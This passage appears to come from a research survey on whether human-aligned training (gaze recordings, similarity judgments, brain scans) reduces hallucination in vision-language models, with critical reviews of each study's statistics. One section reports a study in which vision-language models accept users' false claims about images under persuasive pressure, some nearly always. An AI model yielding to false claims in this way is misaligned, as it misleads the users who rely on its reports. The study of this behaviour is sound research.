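The missing experiment would be fairly simple, because Google DeepMind has released the aligned models. Researchers could build three copies of the same VLM with different vision encoders (the original SigLIP, the AligNet version and the UnAligNet control) and train a new adapter for each in the same way. They could then compare how often each copy wrongly answers yes on POPE, and how many absent objects it names in captions of equal length. Without the control, they couldn't tell whether a reduction in hallucinations came from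 the human judgments or from the stronger teacher.

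## Training models on where people look

Similarity judgments compare whole pictures, so a model can learn little from them about which part of an image supports a statement. Eye movements contain more of that information. People see fine detail only near the center of their gaze, so they move their eyes to whatever they need to inspect. Their eyes then pause there, often for about a fifth of a second. These pauses are called fixations, and an eye tracker can record where each one falls.

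*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person compares two lines in a chart. The person looks from the legend to one line, follows it to the relevant point, reads the value on the axis, and then does the same for the other line. The fixations are therefore a rough list of the evidence the person used. A VLM trained on such lists might learn to inspect the right place before making a claim. To check whether there is a mouse beside a laptop, a person looks at the desk next to it, and a model that did the same might rely less on its language prior.

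Gaze data records where people looked but not what they concluded, and it misses some things they noticed without looking straight at them. People also look back at things they have already seen, partly because they cannot keep a whole picture in memory. A VLM has less need to do this because it receives all the visual tokens at once.

### Recorded gaze and borrowed terms

Not all methods with "gaze" in their names use recordings of people's eyes. Gaze-VLM and Gaze-Guided Reasoner train a model on such recordings, and the finished model needs no eye tracker. The similarly named *GazeVLM* (2025) uses the gaze of a person wearing an eye tracker to make an existing VLM run more efficiently, without any training. GIFT and Conscious Gaze use no human data. In both, "gaze" means the model's own attention, the weights that determine how much each visual token contributes to a step of the computation.

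Large VLMs already match human gaze to some degree without being trained on it. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on 4,887 scenes, instructing them either to search for an object or to view the scene freely. Both models' predictions matched human fixations better when the people had the same goal as the model than when they had the other goal, even in scenes that did not contain the object. Gaze training therefore has to improve on an ability these models already have.

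A close match with human gaze can also be misleading. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four small captioning models and compared their attention with the fixations of 49 people. The two models that wrote captions with an LSTM, an older type of network, matched human fixations 81–89% as well as people matched each other. But their attention was spread almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 image patches, while people's fixations covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. The score depends only on how each map ranks the places in an image, so tiny differences in attention were enough to produce a high score. The two models that used a transformer, as today's VLMs do, reached only 47–74%, although their attention was more concentrated.

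### Gaze-VLM

Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, trained models on video from head-mounted cameras worn during everyday activities. The data included about 33 hours from 80 people, with a record of where each wearer looked. The models had to describe what the wearer was doing, or predict the next two seconds from five seconds of video. Gaze is especially useful for prediction because people often look at an object before they reach for it.

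The method first turns each gaze point into a heat map by blurring the point on the image where the person looked, so the weight is highest there and falls off smoothly around it. It then combines the maps from the last 200 milliseconds, shifting the earlier ones to allow for movement and leaving out any from before a major change in the view. Finally, it adds up the weight inside each image patch $i$ to get that patch's share of the person's gaze, $H_i$. The shares add up to 1.

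The model's attention gives each patch a share too, $A_i$. The training compares the two sets of shares using the KL divergence, as AligNet does:

$$D = \sum_i A_i \ln \frac{A_i}{H_i}$$

The total penalty is the ordinary one for wrong words plus $\lambda D$, where the constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly gaze counts.

Suppose an image has four patches, which show a book, a phone, a lamp and a wall. The person's gaze is 49% on the book, 49% on the phone and 1% on each of the others. A model with 97% of its attention on the book and 1% on each of the others gets a penalty of 0.62. A model with 49% on the book, 49% on the lamp and 1% on each of the others gets a penalty of 1.87. The formula therefore penalizes a model more for attending to things the person ignored than for neglecting things the person looked at. That may keep irrelevant objects out of a description, but it could also lead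 a model to overlook something important that the person saw only in peripheral vision.

Gaze training improved all five VLM designs that Pani and Yang tried. They scored each output by how close its meaning was to a reference description, with 1 as a perfect match. Scores rose by 0.09 to 0.10 for predictions and by 0.05 to 0.07 for descriptions of current activity. The models' attention also became more human-like, as the share of the ten most attended patches that fell within the person's gaze rose from 42% to 68%.

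The researchers then tested hallucination directly on 200 examples from their own data. A rater, who did not know which model had written each output, marked those that mentioned objects or actions clearly absent from the video or unrelated to it. The rater marked 41 outputs from the baseline model (20.5%) and 28 from the gaze-trained one (14.0%), a reduction of about a third. The gaze-trained models also scored higher for meaning, so it is less likely that this one hallucinated less only because it said less.

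This is the most direct evidence that training on human gaze reduces hallucination, but it is weak. It depends on one person's judgments, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the two sets of outputs are treated as independent samples. Pani and Yang say they did not use standard hallucination tests because those tests include no gaze recordings. But their models need gaze recordings only during training, so a trained model could answer POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects without them.

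It is also unclear how much the human data contributed. For OpenFlamingo, one of the five designs, the prediction score rose from 0.65 to 0.75 with gaze training, but only to 0.67 with extra attention layers and no gaze. Other controls, which supplied gaze as text or drew it onto the images, also helped less. None of these controls used gaze from the wrong video, a test that could show whether the model learned from where people looked or benefited only from a constraint on its attention.

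Earlier research gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined two methods that used human data on which image regions mattered to train models to answer questions about images. Random regions worked about as well, even when they changed on every pass through the training data. One of Pani and Yang's results suggests that their method is different. When they used a single gaze point for each frame instead of combining several, the prediction score stayed at 0.65, so not every constraint on attention helps.

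### Six ways to use the same recordings

Sarch and colleagues at Princeton University, Perceptron AI and Carnegie Mellon University included a control with mismatched gaze in their November 2026 study. They recorded 58 people over 7,109 trials as they read charts, counted objects and searched detailed pictures. Participants could zoom in and place markers on things they had already counted or searched.

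Their method, Gaze-Guided Reasoner, trains a VLM on written reasoning guided by eye movements, rather than on the eye movements themselves. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first receives an image, a question and the coordinates of a person's fixations. It writes out its reasoning in steps, each with a location in the image. It does not receive the correct answer, and the researchers discard reasoning that ends in a wrong answer or contradicts itself. They then train a smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, to produce this kind of reasoning from the image and question alone. The vision encoder stays fixed at this stage, so the training can change how the language model uses visual evidence but not what the encoder extracts.

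The six training conditions differ in how they use the fixations. In the first, Gaze-Guided Reasoner, the larger model can ignore some fixations and add other locations. In the second, it receives no fixations. In the third, it can leave out some of the fixated locations but can't add others. In the fourth, it has to write a reasoning step for every fixation. The fifth is the same as the fourth, but uses fixations from a different trial. The sixth skips the larger model and combines the raw coordinates with a transcript of what the person said while solving the problem.

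The researchers also measured how well the locations in a model's reasoning predict where people look. They blur the model's points into a map $q$ and compare it with a map $u$ that is the same everywhere. For $N$ human fixations $h_1, \ldots, h_N$,

$$\text{gaze match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(h_j)}{u}$$

A score of 0 means the model's points predict fixations no better than the uniform map. A score of 1 bit means the model's map is typically twice as high as the uniform map where people looked. Human fixations predict other human fixations with a score of 1.97 bits.

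After this supervised training, most of the models went through reinforcement learning on other questions, which rewarded them almost entirely for correct answers. This stage used no gaze data. The table shows average accuracy on six tests and the gaze match in bits.

| Use of gaze | Accuracy, supervised training | Gaze match | Accuracy, after reinforcement learning | Gaze match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
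| Flexible guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between trials | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Raw fixations and speech | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |

Supervised training on a larger model's examples, without gaze, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points from 55.5%. Using gaze as a flexible guide added another 1.1 points, mostly from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%. This advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning.

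The shuffled condition in the table is a fair control only for the model trained on every fixation. The two have almost the same accuracy, so fixations from the right image improved accuracy no more than fixations from the wrong one. The 9.5-point gap between the flexible guide and the shuffled condition mostly reflects the way the larger model wrote the examples. In a separate test, Sarch and colleagues shuffled the gaze for the flexible guide as well, and accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.4%, so correct gaze added 1.9 points over mismatched gaze. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the published error margins cover repeated tests of a trained model, not repeated training.

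### Claims that the image supports

A model can answer correctly even when its reasoning misdescribes the image, so Sarch and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, check a sample of individual claims from answers to 1,500 questions. A claim passed if the image supported it and the stated location was on or near the right object.

| Share of claims that passed | No gaze | Flexible guide |
|---|---|---|
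| After supervised training | 58.7% | 63.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.5% | 74.9% |

This result is the closest in the study to hallucination, and here the advantage of gaze lasted through reinforcement learning. The share of failures fell from 29.5% to 25.1%, a relative drop of about 15%. Two people who judged 100 of the same outputs agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol on 86% and 84% of them.

However, a claim could also fail because the model described a real object but gave the wrong location. When GPT-6.1-Sol judged only the locations given after reinforcement learning, it rated 79.8% correct for the model without gaze and 84.1% for the model with it. That difference is almost the same as the one in the table, so much of the improvement may come from more accurate locations rather than fewer false statements. Reinforcement learning helped far more than gaze did, raising the share of claims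 that passed by 11.8 points in the model that never used gaze.

Gaze guidance changed how the model reasoned. After reinforcement learning, the model without gaze tended to settle on an answer early and then check it. The share of its reasoning that included such a check was 25.7 percentage points higher than for the original Qwen3-VL-8B. With gaze guidance, the share fell by 6.6 points. That model instead explored slightly more of the image and more often divided the task into steps before answering. Both models gave correct answers equally often, although examining the image before answering seems a sensible defense against hallucination.

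### Full and selective imitation

The experiment is also relevant to the objection that a model trained to perceive as people do would copy their weaknesses. The fairest comparison is between the model trained on every fixation and the one trained on selected fixations, because the larger model prepared both sets of examples the same way. Selection raised accuracy from 55.9% to 62.8% but lowered the match with human gaze from 1.04 to 0.82 bits. The model trained on raw fixations and speech also matched human gaze well, but it was less accurate than the original Qwen3-VL-8B.

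Sarch and colleagues found that the model trained on every fixation often returned to things it had already examined, became confused and got stuck in loops. Looking back helps people make up for limited memory. Training that required a written reason for each glance taught the VLM to look back too, although it does not have the same need to. Two other models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B, showed the same order of results, with the flexible guide best, selected fixations next and every fixation worst. The researchers did not report a version without gaze for these two, so the results confirm the benefit of selecting fixations but not of using gaze at all.

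Pani and Yang's results also favor imitating human gaze only partially. OpenFlamingo's prediction score was 0.63 without the gaze penalty, 0.75 with a moderate penalty and 0.74 with one ten times as strong. Likewise, in the gLocal experiments on similarity judgments, training only to match human answers damaged the model's other abilities.

Selective imitation requires a way to choose what to copy. In Gaze-Guided Reasoner, the larger model makes this choice, and it is instructed to trust the image if the fixations and the image disagree. It uses people's fixations as suggestions about where to look, but draws its own conclusions about what is there. This should protect the smaller model from many human mistakes, but not from the larger model's hallucinations.

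Results from GazeX, a medical model, seem to support imitating human gaze more fully. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, trained it on recordings of five radiologists reading chest X-rays, including the order in which they inspected each region. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the parts of the training that teach this order. GazeX also missed fewer findings and had higher precision than the baseline, Qwen2-VL, when judged against the radiologists' majority opinion.

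The two results are compatible because radiologists learn a professional routine of checking the airways, lungs, heart and other areas in turn so that they miss nothing. A person searching for a face in a crowd has no such routine, and many of their fixations may not help anyone else. Lee and colleagues also averaged nearby fixations into clusters, so GazeX did not have to reproduce every glance.

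Lee and colleagues' evidence on hallucination consists mainly of individual cases. In one, Qwen2-VL generated a report of increased lung volume from an X-ray that showed atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. GazeX correctly identified the atelectasis. The researchers have not yet measured how GazeX affects missed findings and false alarms when radiologists use it.

### GIFT

The three methods trained on human gaze have no published results on POPE or on CHAIR, which counts objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. GIFT and Conscious Gaze have results on both, but they redirect the model's attention while it answers and leave its weights unchanged.

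GIFT, which Qi, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance*, developed mainly at Amazon, addresses a problem called the visual attention sink. Some visual tokens receive a lot of attention whatever the question is, even if they show only background. Amplifying all attention to the image would therefore amplify these tokens too. GIFT instead looks for increases in attention as the model reads the question. For visual token $j$ and the $i$-th token of the question, the "gaze shift" is

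$$\Delta A_{i,j} = \max(A_{i,j} - A_{i-1,j},\ 0)$$

Suppose a patch of wall has an attention weight of 0.30 both before the word "mouse" and at it, while a patch of desk rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The wall gets a shift of 0 and the desk a shift of 0.08, although the wall still has more attention. GIFT averages the shifts over the informative words in the question, such as nouns and verbs, and rescales them to give each visual token a score $S_j$ from 0 to 1.

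As the model writes its answer, GIFT multiplies the attention to each visual token by $e^{\alpha S_j}$, where $S_j$ is the token's score. For LLaVA, $\alpha$ is 5, so a token with the highest score has its weight multiplied by about 148 before all the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. GIFT also strengthens attention to the question, which would otherwise lose weight to the image. Without that step, GIFT raised Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucination rate on a set of open-ended questions from 28.3% to 35.4%. With both steps, the rate fell to 26.4%.

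| Model | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.2% → 39.8% | 15.4% → 10.6% | 79.5% → 81.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.8% → 39.6% | 13.1% → 11.9% | 78.2% → 78.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 24.8% → 21.2% | 9.1% → 7.7% | 86.5% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.4% → 49.4% | 10.6% → 9.3% | 88.5% → 88.7% |

The gains are largest for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the share of named objects that were not in the image fell by almost a third. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, that share fell by about an eighth, and POPE accuracy hardly changed. GIFT relies on the question to find the relevant part of the image, and Qi and colleagues warn that it may focus on the wrong place when much of the question is unrelated to the image.

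### Conscious Gaze

In *Conscious Gaze*, Bu, Yuan and Zhang (2025) intervene only at certain words. In 2,000 captions from the model InstructBLIP, they found that 67% of hallucinations came after the share of attention on the image had dropped below 20%. In one example, a model describing a picnic adds a dog that is not there, apparently because dogs and picnics often appear together in text.

Before each new word, their method takes the 40 to 60 likeliest candidates and computes the model's score $\ell$ for each one with the image and the text so far, with only one of them, and with neither. It combines the four scores:

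$$I = \ell(\text{image, text}) - \ell(\text{image}) - \ell(\text{text}) + \ell(\text{neither})$$

Suppose "dog" scores 3 with both the image and the text, 1 with the image alone, 5 with the text alone and 1 with neither. Its value is 3 − 1 − 5 + 1 = −2. If "basket" scores 6, 2, 3 and 1, its value is 2. When the values of candidate words differ widely, the image strongly affects the choice of word, and the method increases attention to the visual tokens in the model's middle layers. In one test, hallucinations were three times as common at these points (24.2%) as elsewhere (8.1%).

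The size of the benefit depends on how the model originally chose its words. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, where higher F1 scores are better, and on CHAIR with captions of up to 512 tokens. Random sampling picks words in proportion to their probability, and beam search looks for the most likely sequence. VCD and OPERA are earlier methods that adjust the probabilities to reduce hallucinations.

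| Choice of words | POPE F1 | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 79.5 → 86.2 | 54.2% → 51.5% | 16.0% → 13.9% |
| Beam search | 85.0 → 86.1 | 48.7% → 46.2% | 14.0% → 13.2% |
| VCD | 84.3 → 85.0 | 53.9% → 55.8% | 15.9% → 15.5% |
| OPERA | 85.4 → 85.6 | 45.5% → 46.8% | 13.7% → 13.4% |

Conscious Gaze raised the POPE score by 6.7 points with random sampling but by only 1.1 with beam search, which had already removed most of the same errors. Combined with VCD or OPERA, it helped little on POPE and slightly increased the share of captions that mention an absent object. For Qwen-VL, adding it to OPERA lowered the POPE score from 83.3 to 83.0. Bu and colleagues explain that OPERA already suppresses many of the uncertain words, so their method intervenes less often. A method trained on human gaze could face the same limit, since it too would have to correct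 errors that simpler methods leave behind.

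## Comparisons with human brains and behavior across many models

In the experiments on similarity judgments and gaze, researchers trained models to be more human-like. They can also take many finished models, measure how human-like each one is, and check whether the more human-like ones make fewer mistakes. This takes less compute and covers more designs, but finished models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation between human-likeness and accuracy can have other causes. The comparison of 37 LLaVA models had the same weakness, although it measured alignment without human data.

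### How researchers measure brain alignment

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the brain alignment of 12 open-weight VLMs. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of eight people who had looked at thousands of COCO photographs. fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby brain cells. For each photograph, it gives one number for every voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.

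The researchers ran the same photographs through each model's vision encoder and averaged the lists for all the patches into one list per photograph. They then used ridge regression to find the weights $W$ that best convert the encoder's numbers into brain responses:

$$\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Each row of $X$ is the encoder's list of numbers for one photograph, and the same row of $Y$ holds one person's voxel responses to that photograph. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which keeps the regression from fitting noise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

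They fitted the weights on 80% of each person's photographs and used them to predict the responses to the other 20%. A voxel's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. For example, if the regression predicts 1, 2 and 3 for three photographs and the scanner measures 1, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0.5. A model's brain alignment is the average score over all voxels and all eight people, and it ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 across the 12 models.

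A high score means that the encoder's numbers contain the information needed to predict the voxels, not that the encoder works as the brain does. Averaging the patches is also a particular problem for early visual cortex, the areas at the back of the brain that first process signals from the eyes. Each cell there responds to edges and other simple patterns in one small part of the view, but the average discards most of the information about where each pattern is in the picture.

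### Brain alignment and giving way to false claims

Shah and colleagues compared these scores with how often each VLM accepted a user's false claims about a picture, a behavior called sycophancy. A language model wrote the claims at ten levels of persuasiveness, from a simple assertion to invented statistics. The VLM answered AGREE or DISAGREE, and if it disagreed, it received a more forceful second message. Each model judged 6,400 claims about 128 images, in five categories: a wrong object, a wrong attribute, a denial that a visible object was present, a wrong count, and a falsehood backed by an appeal to authority.

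The models accepted from 3.7% of the claims (SmolVLM-500M) to 99.5% (PaliGemma2-10B). Overall brain alignment was not significantly correlated with these rates (correlation −0.255, p = 0.424). If there were no link, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 42% of the time. Shah and colleagues then repeated the analysis for six groups of brain areas. The table gives the correlations between brain alignment and accepting false claims.

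| Brain areas | All false claims | Denials of a visible object |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex (V1 to V4) | −0.441 | −0.597 |
| Visual streams, from early to late areas | −0.244 | −0.413 |
| Areas that respond to places | −0.178 | −0.330 |
| Areas that respond to faces | −0.111 | −0.259 |
| Areas that respond to bodies | −0.069 | −0.204 |
| Areas that respond to words | −0.064 | −0.217 |

The researchers' explanation is that an encoder that captures edges and positions faithfully gives the language model stronger evidence against a false claim. They point out that the correlation of −0.441 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.740 to −0.031, which just excludes zero, and that it stays negative whichever model they leave out. However, when they shuffled the acceptance rates among the models 10,000 times, 7.1% of the shuffles gave a negative correlation at least as strong. The leave-one-out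 check adds little evidence, because any two of the resulting sets share 10 of their 11 models.

The correlation of −0.597 for denials has a p-value of 0.040, the only one below 0.05 in the whole grid of regions and categories. But six regions and five categories make 30 comparisons, and 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 of them would pass the 5% level by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would pass is

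$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

The comparisons aren't independent, since a model that scores high for one region tends to score high for the others, so the real probability is probably lower. The usual correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.0017. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to be about −0.80 to meet that threshold. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their result fails a correction, but they use a threshold of 0.0083, which is for six comparisons. They also say they expected the effect specifically in early visual cortex, but the result still fails the threshold of 0.01 for the five comparisons in that region.

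The acceptance rates are also a doubtful measure of vision. Every claim was false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. SmolVLM-500M came close, accepting only 0.03% of the first messages. Seven of the models accepted less than 16% and the other five accepted more than 80%, three of them at exactly the same rate, 80.7%. This looks more like a tendency to answer one way than a difference in how well the models see. POPE avoids this problem by including questions about present objects as well as absent ones, and including true claims would have avoided it here.

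One model, PaliGemma2-10B, has a large effect on the result. It had both the lowest score for early visual cortex and the highest acceptance rate, and without it the correlation weakens from −0.441 to −0.325. The version in the study had received extra training in writing detailed captions, which does little to prepare a model to disagree with a user.

### Yielding to a user and inventing an object

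Even a solid link between brain-likeness and sycophancy would not show that brain-like models hallucinate less. In sycophancy, the false claim comes from the user. The model may represent the picture correctly and agree anyway, because training on human ratings can reward agreement. In an unprompted hallucination, the model introduces the false claim itself, for example by describing a mouse on a desk when the picture shows none and the user hasn't mentioned one.

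Qwen2-VL-2B accepted 13.4% of the false claims at first and 73.1% after the second message. The picture was the same both times, so the increase came from how the language model responded to pressure. Of the 12 models, it had the highest score for early visual cortex. Its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored slightly lower but accepted only 0.7% of the claims it had first rejected. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can train a model to keep to its answer.

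A false denial, such as agreeing that there is no dog in a picture of a dog, is also the reverse of the usual object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that isn't there. A model can be very good at confirming objects that are present and still report absent ones. CLIP showed this imbalance in the test by Ren and colleagues.

Shah and colleagues propose training an encoder to match recordings from early visual cortex and then repeating their test. That would show whether brain alignment reduces sycophancy. To learn about hallucination, they would also have to count how many absent objects the same models name in ordinary descriptions.

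### Making language models less brain-like

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) deliberately changed brain alignment, but in models that process only text. The models were BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, all small by current standards. The fMRI recordings came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, and from six people who read 11 stories from a radio program.

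During training, the model continued to predict words in the story, which preserved its general ability. At the same time, an added output layer learned to predict a reader's brain activity from the model's representations. Training would normally adjust the representations to help such a layer. Merlin and Toneva reversed that adjustment, so the representations gradually lost information that the layer needed. As a control, they trained other copies the same way but shuffled the order of the brain scans, so the scans no longer matched the text.

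They then compared the two versions on more than 200 datasets that test knowledge of language, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled" is grammatical. The less brain-aligned version did worse overall, although it predicted the words of the story about as well as the control. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings ($p$ = 0.055). With the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the alignment, the GPT-2 difference was inconsistent.

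Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across finished models, but it does not identify the cause. Brain activity during reading depends on the text's meaning and grammar, so removing whatever predicts that activity probably removes some of both. Shuffled scans contain no information about the text, so the control did not remove comparable information. A stricter control would remove a similar amount of information about the text, chosen without using brain data.

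Merlin and Toneva also trained versions of the models to be more brain-aligned. These beat the control in every setting. They did better than the original models in most settings but worse in some, and a developer would care most about the comparison with the originals. The tests measured what a simple classifier can read from a model's representations, so they did not count false statements. The same method could work on a VLM's encoder with brain recordings of people looking at photographs, and researchers could then count each version's hallucinations.

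### 118 vision models under attack

Robustness is easier to compare across many models than hallucination, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested whether more human-like vision models are harder to fool with adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. The study used 118 models from Brain-Score, a public library that scores vision models on 106 tests. Different tests measure how well a model predicts recordings from the visual areas of primate brains, how closely its answers match people's, and how well it handles distorted or unusual pictures.

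The researchers attacked every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods, and changed each pixel's brightness by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 level on a 255-level scale. Average brain alignment explained no more than 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack, a correlation of about 0.36. Average agreement with human behavior explained 7.1%, and only for the weakest attack. Performance on distorted and unusual pictures, which is not a measure of human-likeness, explained up to 27%.

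Some individual tests predicted robustness much better than these averages, and the best ones all concerned texture. Two measured how well a model predicts recordings from V1 and V2, the first areas of visual cortex, in animals viewing natural textures. Others used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and checked whether the model identifies the object by its shape. These results fit the shortcut argument about skin texture. But on many of the behavioral tests, models that matched people's behavior more closely were often less robust against the stronger attacks.

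Early visual areas therefore stand out both here and in the study of 12 VLMs, which is suggestive, but training could be the cause. Developers had trained several of the 118 models on adversarial images, which might make a model both robust and similar to V1. Hoak and colleagues could not test the link more directly because AutoAttack would not run on the seven available models whose first stage simulates V1, so they had to exclude them. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated how robust those seven models are.

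Robustness to pixel changes also predicts hallucination poorly. Xu and colleagues found that standard adversarial training hardly improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE, a benchmark for object hallucination.

### Human alignment and interpretability

Human-likeness might help indirectly if it made a model's errors easier to trace. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested which kinds of human alignment are associated with features people can understand. The researchers split the representations of six vision models into thousands of features, each responding to some kind of visual content. They showed 377 people pictures that strongly activate a feature. The participants then either described the feature in words or clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture.

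On the clicking task, where guessing scores 50, an ordinary image classifier trained only on labels scored 86. CLIP scored 79.7 and SigLIP 71.4, so these two encoders, which many VLMs use, were harder to understand than the classifier. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task.

The correlations depended on the kind of human alignment. Agreement with people about broad categories, measured on THINGS, correlated at 0.84 with the clicking scores and at 0.85 with how well the descriptions fitted the features. Agreement about how alike two pictures look, measured on NIGHTS, had slightly negative, non-significant correlations. The overlap between the image regions that models and people rely on correlated at only 0.14 with the clicking scores. A model can therefore use the same parts of a picture as people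 do but represent them in a way that people cannot follow.

These figures are very uncertain because they come from only six models. The researchers calculated 15 correlations between human alignment and interpretability, and the three significant ones all use the same THINGS scores. The correlation for agreement about broad categories on Levels was in the same direction but was not significant. How tightly a feature's response is confined to one part of the picture predicted interpretability better than any kind of human alignment, with a correlation of 0.91. Clearer features might help an engineer find out why a model reported a mouse, but the study did not count hallucinations.

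### The motion aftereffect in people, monkeys and networks

All these comparisons treat human perception as the standard. A study from York University in Canada instead examined an error in human perception, the motion aftereffect, which can make a still object look slightly displaced in the direction opposite to earlier motion. The study tested 79 people, two macaque monkeys and nine vision networks, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

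Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) give detailed measurements in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks...*, an earlier version with fewer participants. People watched stripes drift to the left or right, saw a picture for a tenth of a second, and clicked where the center of the object had been. After rightward motion, their clicks shifted 0.20 degrees to the left on average, and after leftward motion 0.13 degrees to the right. (A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.)

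The researchers recorded from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognizing objects. They trained a regression to predict an object's position from this activity, then applied it to recordings made after the monkeys had watched the stripes. After rightward motion, the predicted position shifted 0.71 degrees to the left. After leftward motion, it shifted 0.14 degrees to the right, too little to distinguish from chance. The evidence is therefore convincing only for rightward motion.

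Networks that process one image at a time have no record of earlier images, so they cannot show the effect. The researchers added fatigue to five of them, making each unit's response decline over time as the responses of the monkeys' cells did. They also tested two networks that process video. The gap between the positions after leftward and rightward motion was 0.33 degrees for people and 0.84 degrees for the monkeys, but less than 0.02 degrees for each of the seven networks.

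The researchers produced the illusion in some networks by applying a transformation calculated from the monkeys' recordings. But the transformation already contained the shift, so this shows only that a network's representations can carry the effect. To make the illusion arise by itself, Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest connecting the processing of motion and shape, making fatigue more selective, and training networks to report positions as people perceive them. Nobody has tested these changes, as Nautilus points out, and the study did not show that a network with the illusion would perform better at anything. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) lists as a key fact that AI needs such training to work safely alongside people, although the experiments did not measure safety.

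### Whether a model should share human illusions

The human answer in this experiment is wrong for a VLM that describes pictures. Giving the model the illusion would add a hallucination, such as placing a cup to the left when the image shows it in the middle of a table. The networks also located objects well. Before any motion, the correlation between an object's true horizontal position and the position read from the representations was 0.84 for the network VGG-16 and about 0.60 for the monkeys' cells, although the researchers could record only a small sample of the cells.

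The better argument for copying people here is that the mechanism behind the illusion may be useful. *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* (2023) describes how cells that respond to falling water become less sensitive while the flow continues. Such adjustments help a visual system cope with changing surroundings, and the aftereffect is a side effect. A network that adapted in the same way might handle changes in light or weather better. Developers would have to measure that benefit directly, because the illusion shows only that some adaptation has occurred. The benefit would also be limited to video, since a VLM given a single photograph has no earlier scene to adapt to.

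Another reason to give models human illusions is to predict what people will see. Nautilus mentions medical displays, driver assistance and augmented reality as possible uses, and warns that the same ability could help someone deceive people. But a model can predict an illusion without experiencing it. A driver-assistance system could calculate both where a cyclist is and where the driver is likely to see the cyclist, and use the actual position to steer.

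Some networks develop human illusions without any attempt to copy them. *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018) reports that networks trained to predict the next frames of a video, after about 400,000 frames of training, predicted rotation in a still picture of the "rotating snakes", which also seems to turn when people look at it. In *But Still It Moves* (2020), Rideaux and Welchman trained a network to judge the direction and speed of moving images. It developed some of the same biases as people, which the researchers traced to regularities in natural scenes, such as some edge orientations being more common than others.

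If that explanation is right, these errors come from expectations that usually hold but fail on an unusual picture. A VLM's language prior causes a similar error when the model reports a mouse beside a laptop, but that expectation comes from text. Learning from natural scenes could therefore give a model some human illusions along with human skills, even without training on human judgments.

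## World models and childlike visual experience

Similarity judgments, gaze recordings and brain scans add human data to otherwise standard training. A more radical proposal is to change what the model learns from, so that it learns how the world looks and behaves before or alongside language. A model trained on footage of thousands of desks might rely less on expectations from text about what sits beside a laptop.

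The best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to start AMI Labs. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn world models from sensory input and intuitive physics from video. Other researchers still train networks to name objects, but start with blurred, low-contrast images like a newborn's view.

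### The error-accumulation argument

LeCun has long counted hallucination among the limits of language models, and considers it dangerous in fields like healthcare, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. One of his arguments concerns the way these models write. A model that produces one word at a time can go wrong at any word, and each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the probability of a mistake is $e$ at every word, and one mistake is enough to spoil the answer, the probability that an answer of $n$ words is right is

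$$P(\text{all correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

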